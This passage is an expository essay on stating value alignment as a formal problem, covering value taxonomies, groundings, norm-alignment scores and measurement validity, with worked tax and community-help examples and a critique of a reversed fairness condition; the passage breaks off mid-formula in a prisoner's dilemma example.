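# Value alignment as a formal problem: defining and computing whether an agent's behaviour accords with stated human values

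## What it takes to state value alignment as a formal problem

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial system behave in accordance with human values. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Much of the work on the problem tries to build or train systems that behave well. Other work, much of it by researchers on multi-agent systems (programs and people acting in a shared environment), tries to calculate alignment by writing down the values, modelling what happens in the environment, and working out how far what happens serves those values.

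To compute, for example, whether a 20% income tax serves equality, someone must first decide what a value is mathematically, what to score, what alignment is a property of, and whose values count.

Suppose Anna earns 100 a month, Ben earns 50, and neither has savings. Without tax, the gap between them is 50. A 20% tax leaves Anna with 80 and Ben with 40, which narrows the gap to 40, but Anna still has twice as much as Ben. (If the treasury returns the 30 it collects in equal shares, they finish with 95 and 55, and the ratio falls too.) So "equality" needs a mathematical form before anyone can compute with it. A value might be represented as a position in a ranking of values, a reward function, or a target level of satisfaction. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021; first presented at a workshop in 2019) uses a value-based preference, which is a number from -1 to 1 that measures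 how much a given agent prefers one state of the world to another with respect to one value.

What gets scored matters just as much. Anna and Ben both had nothing before payday, so payday creates a gap between them with or without the tax. Someone who scores the *change* across payday will count the taxed payday as a loss for equality. Someone who scores the final *state* and compares it with the untaxed one will find an improvement of 10. A third person may think equality concerns the *act*, and that a flat rate is equal because it treats everyone alike, whatever it leaves in their accounts. If Anna and Ben swap jobs every month, someone who scores the *history* of the year will find it perfectly equal, although each payday is unequal.

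Stating the problem also requires choosing the bearer of the score, the thing whose alignment is measured. It could be the tax rule itself, which is a norm. In this field, a norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires actions or changes their outcome, and here it is always set by a designer or an authority. The bearer could also be one taxpayer's policy (the rule by which she picks an action in each state), the taxpayer as an agent, or the whole economy with its laws and its people. Sierra and colleagues choose norms because norms govern behaviour, which is a fair reason as long as the agents obey them.

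Sierra and colleagues attach every preference to the agent who holds it, so whether a norm is aligned always depends on whose preferences are used. If Anna cares about the ratio and Ben about the gap, the same tax gets two different scores. Scoring it for both of them together requires an aggregation function, which merges several scores into one.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of value alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some authors define alignment as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, others as a preference among norms. Two papers that both report alignment may therefore have measured different things.

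### States, paths and norms

Sierra and colleagues model the world as a labelled transition system, a standard tool in theoretical computer science. The system is a triple $(S, A, T)$, where $S$ is a set of states, $A$ a set of actions, and $T \subseteq S \times A \times S$ a set of transitions. A transition $(s, a, s')$ means that action $a$ can take the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. In their example, a worker has an amount $x$ in state $s$, and receiving a salary leads to a state $s'$ in which the worker has $x + \text{salary}$. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended, such as receiving a salary, paying rent, and receiving the next salary.

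In this account, a norm is a logical formula that specifies the conditions under which an agent can or cannot perform an action, and what holds afterwards. Applying a set of norms $N$ to the world $(S, A, T)$ produces what Sierra and colleagues call a normative world, $(S_N, A, N, T_N)$, in which some transitions lead to different states and new states may appear. The 20% tax redirects the salary transition to a state $s''$ where the worker has $x + 0.8 \cdot \text{salary}$. This makes the tax question tractable, because the same score can be computed for both the world with the tax and the world without it.

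Designers can enforce a norm by regimenting it or by using incentives. Regimenting a norm makes the forbidden action unavailable, as when payroll software has no option for paying wages untaxed. Incentives leave the action available but add a fine or a bonus. Sierra and colleagues describe norms as positive and negative incentives, but they also postulate that the world changes only through admissible events and through actions that comply with the regulations. Under that postulate, a tax norm works as if employers withheld the tax at source, so no one can evade it. To study evasion, a modeller has to add an action for hiding income, with its own transitions, some of which end in a fine.

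### Probabilities, policies and rewards

Hiding income to evade tax may or may not lead to a fine, but a labelled transition system records only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

A Markov decision process supplies the odds. This is the usual model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. It consists of states $S$ and actions $A$ as before, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the current state and action alone and not on the route by which the agent arrived. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and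 the agent normally looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose Anna's reward is the money she keeps, and she can either declare her 100 or hide it. If she declares it, she keeps 80. If she hides it, inspectors catch her with probability 0.1, and she then pays the tax of 20 plus a fine of 50 and keeps 30. Hiding is worth $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 30 = 93$ on average, so a policy that maximises her reward hides the money. Ben's employer reports his wages automatically, and he keeps 40. The expected gap between them is now $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 10 = 55$, which is wider than the gap of 50 without the tax. If the chance of detection rises to 0.3, hiding is worth only 79, so Anna declares and the gap returns to 40.

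In this example, changes in enforcement and in how Anna responded to it reversed the verdict, even though the wording of the tax stayed the same. This is why it matters so much whether the score is assigned to a norm or to a policy.

The word "value" can mislead here, because in reinforcement learning a "value function" estimates how much reward the agent can expect in the long run. It reflects values such as fairness or equality only if somebody has built them into the reward.

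### Values in psychology, and the step to outcomes

The notion of value in this literature comes largely from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) gives six features that all values share. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, and they refer to desirable goals that motivate people. They hold across particular actions and situations, which separates them from norms and attitudes. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. People also rank values by importance, and when several values bear on a choice, their relative importance guides what people do.

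Sierra and colleagues treat values as standards and goals that apply across situations, but they leave feeling out of the mathematics. They also assume that each society adopts a finite set of basic values, orders them, and designs norms to match. Formalising a value takes work because, when it applies equally to wages, schools and courtrooms, a programmer cannot tell from the value alone which variable to read.

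*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) argues that AI research has drawn too little on the psychology of values, and that most such research treats values as abstract entities with a preference ordering and ignores their dynamics. In Schwartz's theory, an action that pursues one value has consequences that conflict with some other values and agree with others. Some pairs of values therefore conflict systematically, which a weighted list does not capture.

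Schwartz also writes that people judge what is good or bad by the possible consequences for the values they cherish. Sierra and colleagues go further and adopt a consequentialist view, on which a value gets its worth and social meaning from the outcomes of the actions aligned with it. Schwartz's remark describes how people judge and does not show that only outcomes matter. The assumption is still useful, because it allows alignment to be calculated from transitions between states of the world. If a state has a degree of goodness with respect to equality, then an action is good to the extent that it leads to a better state.

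Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that consequentialism eventually commits them to commensurable values, meaning values that can be compared on a common scale. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues avoid this commitment in *CAVA*, a framework for reasoning about values in changing contexts. They rank options by partial orders, which allow two values to have no ranking between them.

Rights are harder to include. If two tax offices collect the same 20%, but one does so by opening private letters, the resulting bank balances are identical, and so is any score computed only from them. A modeller who anticipates this can add the number of opened letters to the description of the state, but the violation then becomes one more quantity that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that reinforcement learning agents,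 which maximise reward over time, fit consequentialist theories well, while rights work as constraints that resist aggregation. It may therefore be difficult to guarantee that an agent guided mainly by an optimisation function will respect them. He adds that the method may limit which values engineers can load, although they sometimes hope to solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards.

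### From arguments about taxes to degrees of alignment

Researchers in AI and law modelled disagreements about values, including the tax question, well before anyone computed a degree of alignment. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon described a dispute in which one side wants higher taxes for the sake of equality and the other wants lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. The two sides accept each other's facts and think both goals are good, but they disagree about which goal matters more.

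His model starts from a network of arguments, some of which attack others. To this he adds a set of values, a function that assigns to each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each defined by how it orders the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack to the attacker's. The case for enterprise therefore fails to defeat the case for higher taxes for an audience that puts equality first, but succeeds for one that puts enterprise first. Some arguments survive under every ordering, so people with different values can still agree on a conclusion. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A, where A and B promote one value and C promotes another. Every audience accepts C. If C's value ranks higher, B's attack on it fails. If C's value ranks lower, C fails to defeat A, and A defeats B, which leaves C undefeated.

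Later work linked arguments to states of the world. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, describe transition systems that label every move according to whether it promotes (+), demotes (–) or is neutral (=) towards each value. They work through the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. At one point he can make progress by taking either the seeds or the dog, and he takes the dog because that also promotes friendship. The labels are enough to decide this case, but they would not be enough to choose between a 1% tax and a 40% tax if both were labelled as promoting equality.

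Someone also has to label which actions promote which values. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009) pointed out that these labels are open to debate, because values are abstract and people interpret them in many ways. They defined values as preferences and proposed patterns of argument for establishing whether a value had been promoted or demoted. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, the same group noted that agents may agree on having a value and still disagree about what constitutes it.

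Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this line of work is close to their own, and add a demand from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that autonomous systems should *provably* comply with values. They distinguish this analytic approach from writing guidelines and certification standards, and from treating values as design requirements from the start. Their framework replaces the three labels with a number between -1 and 1, and defines a norm's degree of alignment as the average of those numbers over the paths of the world it governs. They also calculate how far a norm supports a value, whereas an earlier proposal for choosing norms had assumed it.

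### Stated values, learned values and other targets

Developers of language models mostly rely on human feedback instead. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer, so the ratings convey values that nobody has to state. Researchers look for those values afterwards. *Value Imprint* (2024) presents a technique for auditing the human values embedded in such feedback data, and *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values in real conversations with the model Claude. Explicit specification starts with a list of values that anyone can read and dispute. In *CAVA*, McKinlay and colleagues give this openness as their main reason for preferring symbolic models to opaque trained ones.

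A designer might also align a machine to something other than values. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, which a program that collects taxes can illustrate. The program could follow *instructions* and take 20% from everybody, including people the legislator never had in mind. It could follow the *expressed intention* behind the instruction and spare those people. It could follow Anna's *revealed preferences*, which are not to pay, or her *informed preferences*, which are what she would want if she were rational and knew what the tax pays for. It could serve her *interests*, such as her health and security, regardless of what she wants. Or it could act on *values* and do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

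Gabriel finds each of the first five incomplete. People give careless instructions, form harmful intentions, and adapt their preferences to deprivation. Even an action in the collective interest may wrong someone, as when a society prevents violence by punishing an innocent person. He favours principles that combine these considerations, but notes that in practice a machine would align with people's beliefs about value, not with value itself.

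The formal work belongs with Gabriel's sixth target, although its mathematics consists of preferences that somebody states with respect to a named value. Nobody infers these preferences from Anna's conduct, so her tax-dodging does not count as evidence that she thinks little of equality. According to Gabriel, it remains difficult to decide which values to choose and who has the right to choose them. In the notation of Sierra and colleagues, these are the set of values $V$ and the set of agents $G$, and someone must specify both before the calculation can begin.

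## Giving a value a measurable meaning

Once the set of values $V$ and the set of agents $G$ are fixed, each value in $V$ is still only a word. It needs a grounding, which is a measurable property or function that gives the value its meaning in a particular setting. The gap and the ratio were two such groundings for equality between Anna and Ben.

Sierra and colleagues start from numbers that express how much an agent prefers one state to another. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, address the earlier step of turning the word for a value into something a program can check. Their running example is fairness in uHelp, an app people use to find help within their social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party.

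### The value taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a taxonomy $(N, E, I)$, in which nodes $N$ are joined by arrows $E$ that lead from general concepts to more specific ones. Each node is either a label node, which holds an abstract concept such as fairness, or a property node, which holds a condition that a program can verify, for example that a member has offered help more often than she has asked for it. The third component, $I$, gives each node an importance or leaves it undefined.

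Property nodes must be at the bottom of the diagram, because a concrete condition cannot be more general than a concept. The diagram need not be a tree, since a node can have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" falls under both equality and social justice. However, the arrows never form a loop.

In the uHelp taxonomy, fairness covers balanced give and take, balanced division of labour, and fair reward. Balanced give and take has two properties: $p_1$ compares a member's requests for help with her offers, and $p_2$ compares her requests with the number of times someone chose her to help. Balanced division of labour has one property, $p_3$, which measures how evenly volunteers share the tasks. Fair reward has no property yet, so it cannot affect any score, even if users consider it important.

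Importance runs from -1 to 1 in the example, and negative numbers mean opposition to the value. Schwartz's questionnaire uses a scale from -1 to 7, with a single step for opposition. Negative numbers are useful for values that some people oppose. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a human annotator coded 57% of the mentions of human likeness as positive and 33% as negative, although every mention of honesty was positive.

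The importance weights have to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's:

$$I(n) = \mathcal{A}\{\,I(n') : n' \text{ is a child of } n\,\}$$

Osman and d'Inverno require three things of the function $\mathcal{A}$. The order of the children must not matter (symmetry). If all the children have importance $i$, the parent must also have importance $i$ (idempotence). Raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's (monotonicity). The parent's importance therefore always lies between those of its least and most important children. They conclude that $\mathcal{A}$ should be an averaging operator, and they use the ordinary mean.

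The mean, median and maximum all meet these conditions, but they can give different results. For children with importance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the parent's importance is 0.4 under the mean, 0.2 under the median and 0.9 under the maximum. With the mean, adding a less important child also lowers the parent's importance. Suppose a community grounds give and take in $p_1$ alone, with importance 0.8, and then adds $p_2$ as a minor check with importance 0.2. The importance of give and take drops to 0.5, although nobody has come to care less about it.

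Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a program could check the properties without the labels. They keep the labels so that people can see what a property is supposed to stand for and argue about it.

### Two communities and one word

The first community to use uHelp was a group of single mothers. They took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer it. When the developers later discussed the app with a group that supports older people, that definition conflicted with the group's values. Older members mostly ask for help and volunteers mostly give it, and nobody objects to that. This group wanted the work to be shared evenly among the volunteers.

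Osman and d'Inverno handle this by letting the general taxonomy grow while each community sets its own importance weights. The group supporting older people gives $p_1$ and $p_2$ a weight of 0 and $p_3$ a weight of 0.9. The single mothers see the new property and decide they like it too, so they choose 0.8 for $p_1$, 0 for $p_2$ and 0.7 for $p_3$.

Suppose Rosa, who is 82, asks for help ten times in a month and never offers any. By the mothers' original standard she is exactly the member they wanted to keep out. By the other group's standard her behaviour is irrelevant, and only the volunteers' workloads count. Say four volunteers did 4, 3, 2 and 1 of her ten tasks. To even this out, two of the ten tasks would have to change hands, so one reasonable measure of the distance from an equal split is $\Delta = 0.2$. Osman and d'Inverno then compare $\Delta$ with a tolerance $\epsilon$:

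$$sd(p_3) = \begin{cases} 1 - \Delta/\epsilon & \text{if } \Delta < \epsilon \\ -(\Delta - \epsilon)/(\Delta_{\max} - \epsilon) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $sd$ is the degree to which the property is satisfied. With a tolerance of 0.4, Rosa's volunteers score 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.25 they score 0.2, and with 0.1 they score about -0.15. The largest possible $\Delta$ here is 0.75, when one person does everything. Osman and d'Inverno leave the tolerance to whoever applies the model, so that person can change a community's rating from fair to unfair without changing the definition of fairness.

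### From properties to a score

To score the behaviour of an entity $e$, such as a whole community, against the taxonomy $V_c$ for its context, Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's satisfaction by its importance, add up the results and divide by the number of properties:

$$A(e, V_c) = \frac{\sum_{p} I_c(p)\, sd(e,p)}{|N_{\phi,c}|}$$

In their example, a community has incentives to volunteer and norms that spread the tasks. It satisfies $p_1$ to degree 0.5 and $p_3$ to degree 0.9, with respective weights of 1 and 0.5, so its alignment with fairness is $(0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475$.

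| Variation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 0.95 / 2 | 0.475 |
| Both properties fully satisfied | 1.5 / 2 | 0.75 |
| Both weights halved | 0.475 / 2 | 0.238 |
| $p_2$ kept, with weight 0 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.317 |
| Divided by the sum of the weights | 0.95 / 1.5 | 0.633 |

A community that did everything right would score only 0.75, so 0.475 is better than it looks. Halving both weights halves the score to 0.238, although the members behave as before and still consider $p_1$ twice as important as $p_3$. If low weights mean that a community cares less about fairness, the lower score is defensible, but it then mixes how well people behave with how much they care, and nobody can tell from 0.238 which of the two is low.

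The fourth row is more awkward. Osman and d'Inverno define a taxonomy for a particular context as one that keeps all the nodes of the general taxonomy and changes only their weights. They describe removing the irrelevant branches as an optional step that makes the diagram easier to read. Yet they get 0.475 only if $p_2$ is removed first, which raises the score by half.

Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes these problems. The resulting score is the share of the attainable maximum, it stays the same when all the weights shrink by the same factor, and properties with zero weight don't affect it. If some weights are negative, the divisor should be the sum of the weights' absolute values, because weights of 1 and -1 would otherwise add up to zero. However, the score no longer reflects how strongly a community cares about fairness, so anyone who wants to weigh fairness against another value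 has to add that information back separately.

The scale of satisfaction also needs settling. Osman and d'Inverno state that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, but their formulas for $p_1$ and $p_3$ give numbers from -1 to 1. Completely failing a cherished property adds 0 on the 0 to 1 scale, as if the property were irrelevant, but counts against the community on the -1 to 1 scale.

### A grounding that rewards the wrong behaviour

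The property that was supposed to catch greedy members reads as follows:

$$p_1: \quad \frac{\#\text{requests}}{\#\text{offers}} > 1$$

Suppose Marta asks for help eight times and offers it twice. Her ratio is 4, so she satisfies $p_1$. Joana offers eight times and asks twice, so her ratio is 0.25 and she fails. The condition favours people who ask for more help than they offer, the opposite of what the single mothers wanted.

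The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same fault. If $R$ is the ratio, the formula assigns $(R-1)/(R_{\max}-1)$ when $R$ is above 1 and $R-1$ otherwise. If $R_{\max}$ is 10, Marta gets 0.33 and Joana gets -0.75. A member who asks and never offers has no finite ratio, and capping it at $R_{\max}$ gives her a perfect 1. The incentives in the worked example would also backfire, because more volunteering lowers $R$ and therefore the score. With $R_{\max} = 5$, the satisfaction of 0.5 describes a community with three requests for every offer.

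The condition for $p_2$ is also reversed, although the example in the formal definition of a taxonomy, where offers exceed requests, is correct. Osman and d'Inverno describe the ratio as "greater than 1" in the 2024 conference version, and the reversed conditions remain in a February 2026 revision. The properties are only illustrations, and the framework does not depend on them, but none of its own checks could have caught the mistake. Coherence concerns the weights, not what the properties mean. All the scores fall in the permitted range, and 0.475 looks like an ordinary result for a middling community.

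Reversing the inequality corrects the sign, but the measure may still not match what the users mean. It now ranks highest a member who gives constantly and never asks. That suits a community worried about greed, but it is hardly *balanced* give and take. A measure of balance should penalise departures from 1 in both directions, for instance by using $|\log R|$, which treats ratios of 4 and 1/4 as equally far off. Only the users can decide which of these two meanings they intend, though a careful programmer could find the sign error without them.

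### Who supplies the grounding

Osman and d'Inverno divide the work so that stakeholders agree on the abstract concepts and engineers define the properties. The people who define the properties may therefore not belong to the community, and may use a notation its members can't read. Osman and d'Inverno add that programs might one day help by learning groundings from data.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, has proposed a "value hierarchy" to make the engineers' part visible. Delft Design for Values (2018), a Dutch institute for the ethics of design, describes how engineers using it translate values into norms, which are general guidelines for the designer, and then translate the norms into design requirements. In his example of housing for chickens, the value is animal welfare, a norm might be that hens should have enough living space, and a requirement might fix the floor area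 for each hen.

In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation from specification. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, and specification makes it precise enough to guide decisions in a specific context. One person may define animal welfare by whether animals can meet their natural needs, and another by how the animals feel. The first definition leads to measurements of space and the second to measurements of stress, so even careful measurements of space will not satisfy someone who holds the second definition.

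*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, applies the hierarchy to autonomy. One norm is not to manipulate users' decisions, and one resulting requirement is that the system always show the available options with their pros and cons. According to the guide, no layer follows deductively from another. Osman and d'Inverno, like Sierra and colleagues, hope for systems that are *provably* aligned, but this limits what can be proved. A proof can establish that a program always shows the pros and cons, but people have to argue about whether that respects autonomy.

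They also have to decide who takes part in the argument. The Amsterdam Economic Board's workshop report *Value hierarchy* describes two options. Representatives of all interest groups can determine the values together, which takes a lot of work, or a smaller group can do it and record how it reached its decisions, so that others can hold it to account. One participant suggested keeping the translations in an online document that more and more people could contribute to. If the uHelp developers had published $p_1$ in plain words, as "members should ask for help more often than they offer it", I suspect a single mother reading it would have objected.

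It also matters whether people report their own values or what they believe their community values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants write and rank three to five principles for a chosen topic. Later they choose and rank values for a specific question, first from what they believe is their community's point of view and then from their own. Osman and d'Inverno's notation can express this distinction because it separates a person's own values from their beliefs about someone else's.

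### Finding the values that matter in a context

Before anyone can give a value a measurable meaning, someone has to identify it as relevant. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, argue that general lists such as Schwartz's are a poor starting point for concrete applications. They define a context-specific value as one that applies in a particular context and is defined within it. On social media, for example, privacy may mean control over how others collect and spread one's information, while physical health is probably not relevant.

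In the Axies method, a small group of annotators reads opinions that people have written about a topic. Software selects each new opinion to differ as much as possible in meaning from those already shown, so the annotators see a wide range without reading everything. Each annotator works alone to list values and keywords, and the group then merges the lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values.

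Liscio and colleagues used Axies to identify values in 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting Covid-19 measures and 3,221 about a municipality's energy policy. Two groups of three annotators worked on both topics. Their lists of values included mental health, economic security and autonomy for Covid, and landscape preservation and energy independence for energy. Two raters with a background in policy making then judged how useful each value would be to a policy maker. For both topics, they rated the topic's Axies values much more useful than Schwartz's. The evidence is modest because there were only two raters, who discussed their disagreements and then rated everything again, but the difference was large.

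The lists also varied with the people who made them. For Covid-19, one group listed fairness and the other equality, and only one group listed "acceptance of misbehavior". Liscio and colleagues still conclude that the results don't depend on who applies the method. They tested this by checking whether crowd workers attached corresponding values from the two lists to the same opinions, so two values could match even if they were worded differently.

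Axies produces a name, some keywords and a goal for each value. The goal for economic prosperity, for example, is "being able to pay and afford what you need". This is a much better label than "security", but a program cannot check it without a list of needs, prices and a period of time.

A more specific label does not always settle what to do, either. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) imagine a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. One person defends the factory for the good of the community, and another opposes it for the same reason. A property that counts jobs, pollution, or some mixture of the two would settle the matter for a computer. Tzeng and Dignum also warn that a concrete definition that works today may become outdated, which is a reason to keep the abstract label next to it.

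### Testing whether a grounding measures the value

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply methods from the social sciences to computing. They call the abstract thing a construct and the chosen way of measuring it an operationalisation, which corresponds to a grounding. They also give tests for finding mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation.

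The simplest test is face validity, which is whether the results look plausible. If the uHelp developers had printed the five "fairest" members according to $p_1$, they would have found Marta near the top and probably looked for the mistake. The test is subjective, and a bad grounding can pass it, but running it takes almost no effort.

Another test compares the scores with other measurements of the same construct. If members' ratings of one another's fairness went down as $p_1$ went up, something would be wrong. But the comparison has to be with a measure that people have already validated. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a tool for predicting crime from arrest records will agree with other tools that use arrest records. Similarly, $p_1$ and $p_2$ would probably agree because both have the inequality the wrong way round.

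A grounding should also give similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next in a system that judged teachers by their students' test results. They also describe how Britain's Universal Credit system could count two monthly pay cheques as one month's income if both fell within its 30-day window. Similarly, a uHelp member who receives help in December and returns it in January will look greedy or generous depending on when the measurement period ends.

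A subtler failure occurs when a grounding measures something else along with the value. American hospitals used software that chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs, on the assumption that those who need the most care cost the most. But costs also depend on access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black patients differed in health from white patients with similar predicted costs. The property $p_2$ has the same problem, because the number of times people choose a volunteer depends on her popularity as well as her willingness. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a case in which some volunteers are never chosen, so the app stops them from asking for help, and the developers add $p_1$ to compensate.

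Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether the scores predict what they ought to predict and what happens once people use them. If $p_3$ captures a fair division of labour, volunteers in groups with high scores should be less likely to quit out of resentment. But $p_3$ counts tasks, so a group could score well even if one member does all the night shifts and quits because of it. As for consequences, judging schools by test scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test. A corrected $p_1$ would invite something similar, because members could raise the score by offering help when nobody needs it.

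Some properties, such as whether a reply was respectful, require judgement, and a designer might leave that judgement to a language model. The value's measurable meaning then depends partly on how consistently the model judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models used as judges.

None of these tests can establish which meaning of fairness is right. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct because it has several, sometimes conflicting, meanings. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

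A small example shows why both sides cannot be satisfied. Suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and that a tool has the same error rates in both, flagging 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flagged person has an 80% chance of reoffending. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so the chance is only 50%. Whenever the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot be fair in both senses.

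Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a dispute about values, and that the mathematics makes it hard for the people affected to see. The taxonomy helps show at which level people disagree. The single mothers and the group supporting older people disagree about labels, which no measurement will settle. People who disagree about whether to count offers or completed tasks share a label but differ over its properties, and the tests can help them.

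### Duties about acts

All the properties so far concern outcomes or running totals. Osman and d'Inverno insist that a property can also concern an act itself, such as the rule that lying is never acceptable. They don't prescribe a language for writing properties, so a designer could use deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is forbidden.

The rule can be written down, but the state still has to contain a record of the act, as it did with the tax office that opened private letters. The alignment formula also averages the rule's satisfaction with that of the other properties. Suppose a community satisfies $p_1$ (with the sign corrected) and $p_3$ to degree 0.9 each, and a third property forbids lying in requests for help. All three have weight 1, and the members lie constantly, which gives the third property a satisfaction of -1. The community still scores $(0.9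 + 0.9 - 1)/3 \approx 0.27$ and counts as aligned. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, the third property gets 0 and the community scores 0.6.

This is a small example of Gabriel's worry about rights. The general form of Osman and d'Inverno's definition does not require an average, so a designer could use the lowest satisfaction instead, which here is -1. But then a slightly uneven workload could also determine the whole score. A designer who regards the ban on lying as absolute would do better to check for lies first and score only behaviour that contains none.

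The program would still have to detect lies by comparing what a member wrote with what she believed. uHelp's records of requests and offers contain only what she wrote, so a designer would have to use a countable proxy, such as complaints from other members. The number of complaints also depends on who is willing to complain.

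## Computing how well a norm serves a value

A grounding rates one situation at a time. For example, a program can use uHelp's June records to calculate how evenly the volunteers shared the work that month. But a norm, such as a limit on requests per member, also affects every following month, and it may help in one month and hurt in another. Scoring the norm therefore requires combining many such ratings into one number.

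### From a preference to a degree of alignment

Sierra and colleagues write the value-based preference as $\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_v(s,s')$, which is positive if agent $\alpha$ prefers $s'$ to $s$ with respect to value $v$ and negative if $\alpha$ prefers $s$. It has to depend on how far each state satisfies $\Phi_v$, the set of properties relevant to the value:

$$\mathsf{Prf}_v(s,s') = f\big(P(s \models \Phi_v),\; P(s' \models \Phi_v)\big)$$

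A grounding supplies $P(s \models \Phi_v)$, the degree to which state $s$ satisfies the properties $\Phi_v$. Sierra and colleagues give one worked example but otherwise leave both $P$ and $f$ to future work.

To score a norm $n$, they apply it to the world and take the average preference over every transition of every path in the resulting normative world:

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p \in paths} \sum_{d=1}^{length(p)} \mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_v(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\sum_{p \in paths} length(p)}$$

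The symbols $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ stand for the states before and after the $d$-th transition of path $p$. This average is the norm's degree of alignment. Suppose a norm leaves only two paths, one with transitions scored 0.2 and -0.1 and one with a single transition scored 0.5. Its degree of alignment is then $0.6/3 = 0.2$. Sierra and colleagues call a norm aligned if its degree of alignment is positive and misaligned if it is negative.

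The definition is hard to apply as it stands. If agents can return to an earlier state, the number of paths is infinite. Taken literally, "every path" also includes every stretch of a longer path, so some transitions count more than others without good reason. In a chain of three transitions, the middle one belongs to four such stretches and each outer one to only three.

For practical use, Sierra and colleagues therefore propose Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average from random cases. They draw $x$ random paths, all of length $l$, add up the preferences, and divide by $x \cdot l$. They also define the relative alignment of two norms as a simple difference:

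$$\mathsf{RAlgn}^{\alpha}_{n_1/n_2,v} = \mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n_1,v} - \mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n_2,v}$$

The same formulas work for several values or several people once someone has chosen an aggregation function.

### Three taxes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues try this out on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both gain less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The players, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, play ten rounds, and the state of the world is the pair $(x, y)$ of their accumulated gains.

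Three norms tax the gains from each round. Under $n_0$ there is no tax. The incremental tax $n_1$ takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains. The fixed tax $n_2$ takes a third of everything. The players keep these amounts, with $\alpha$'s listed first:

| Round | $n_0$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only $\beta$ defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
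| Only $\alpha$ defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The value is equality, and Sierra and colleagues offer four readings of it, all from $\alpha$'s point of view. They number them 7 to 10:

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}} - \frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}} \tag{7}$$

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \left(1 - \frac{|y'-x'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}\right) \cdot \frac{x'-x}{\max\{x',x\}} \tag{8}$$

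$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{x'-x}{2\max\{x',x\}} - \frac{y'-y}{2\max\{y',y\}} \tag{9}$$

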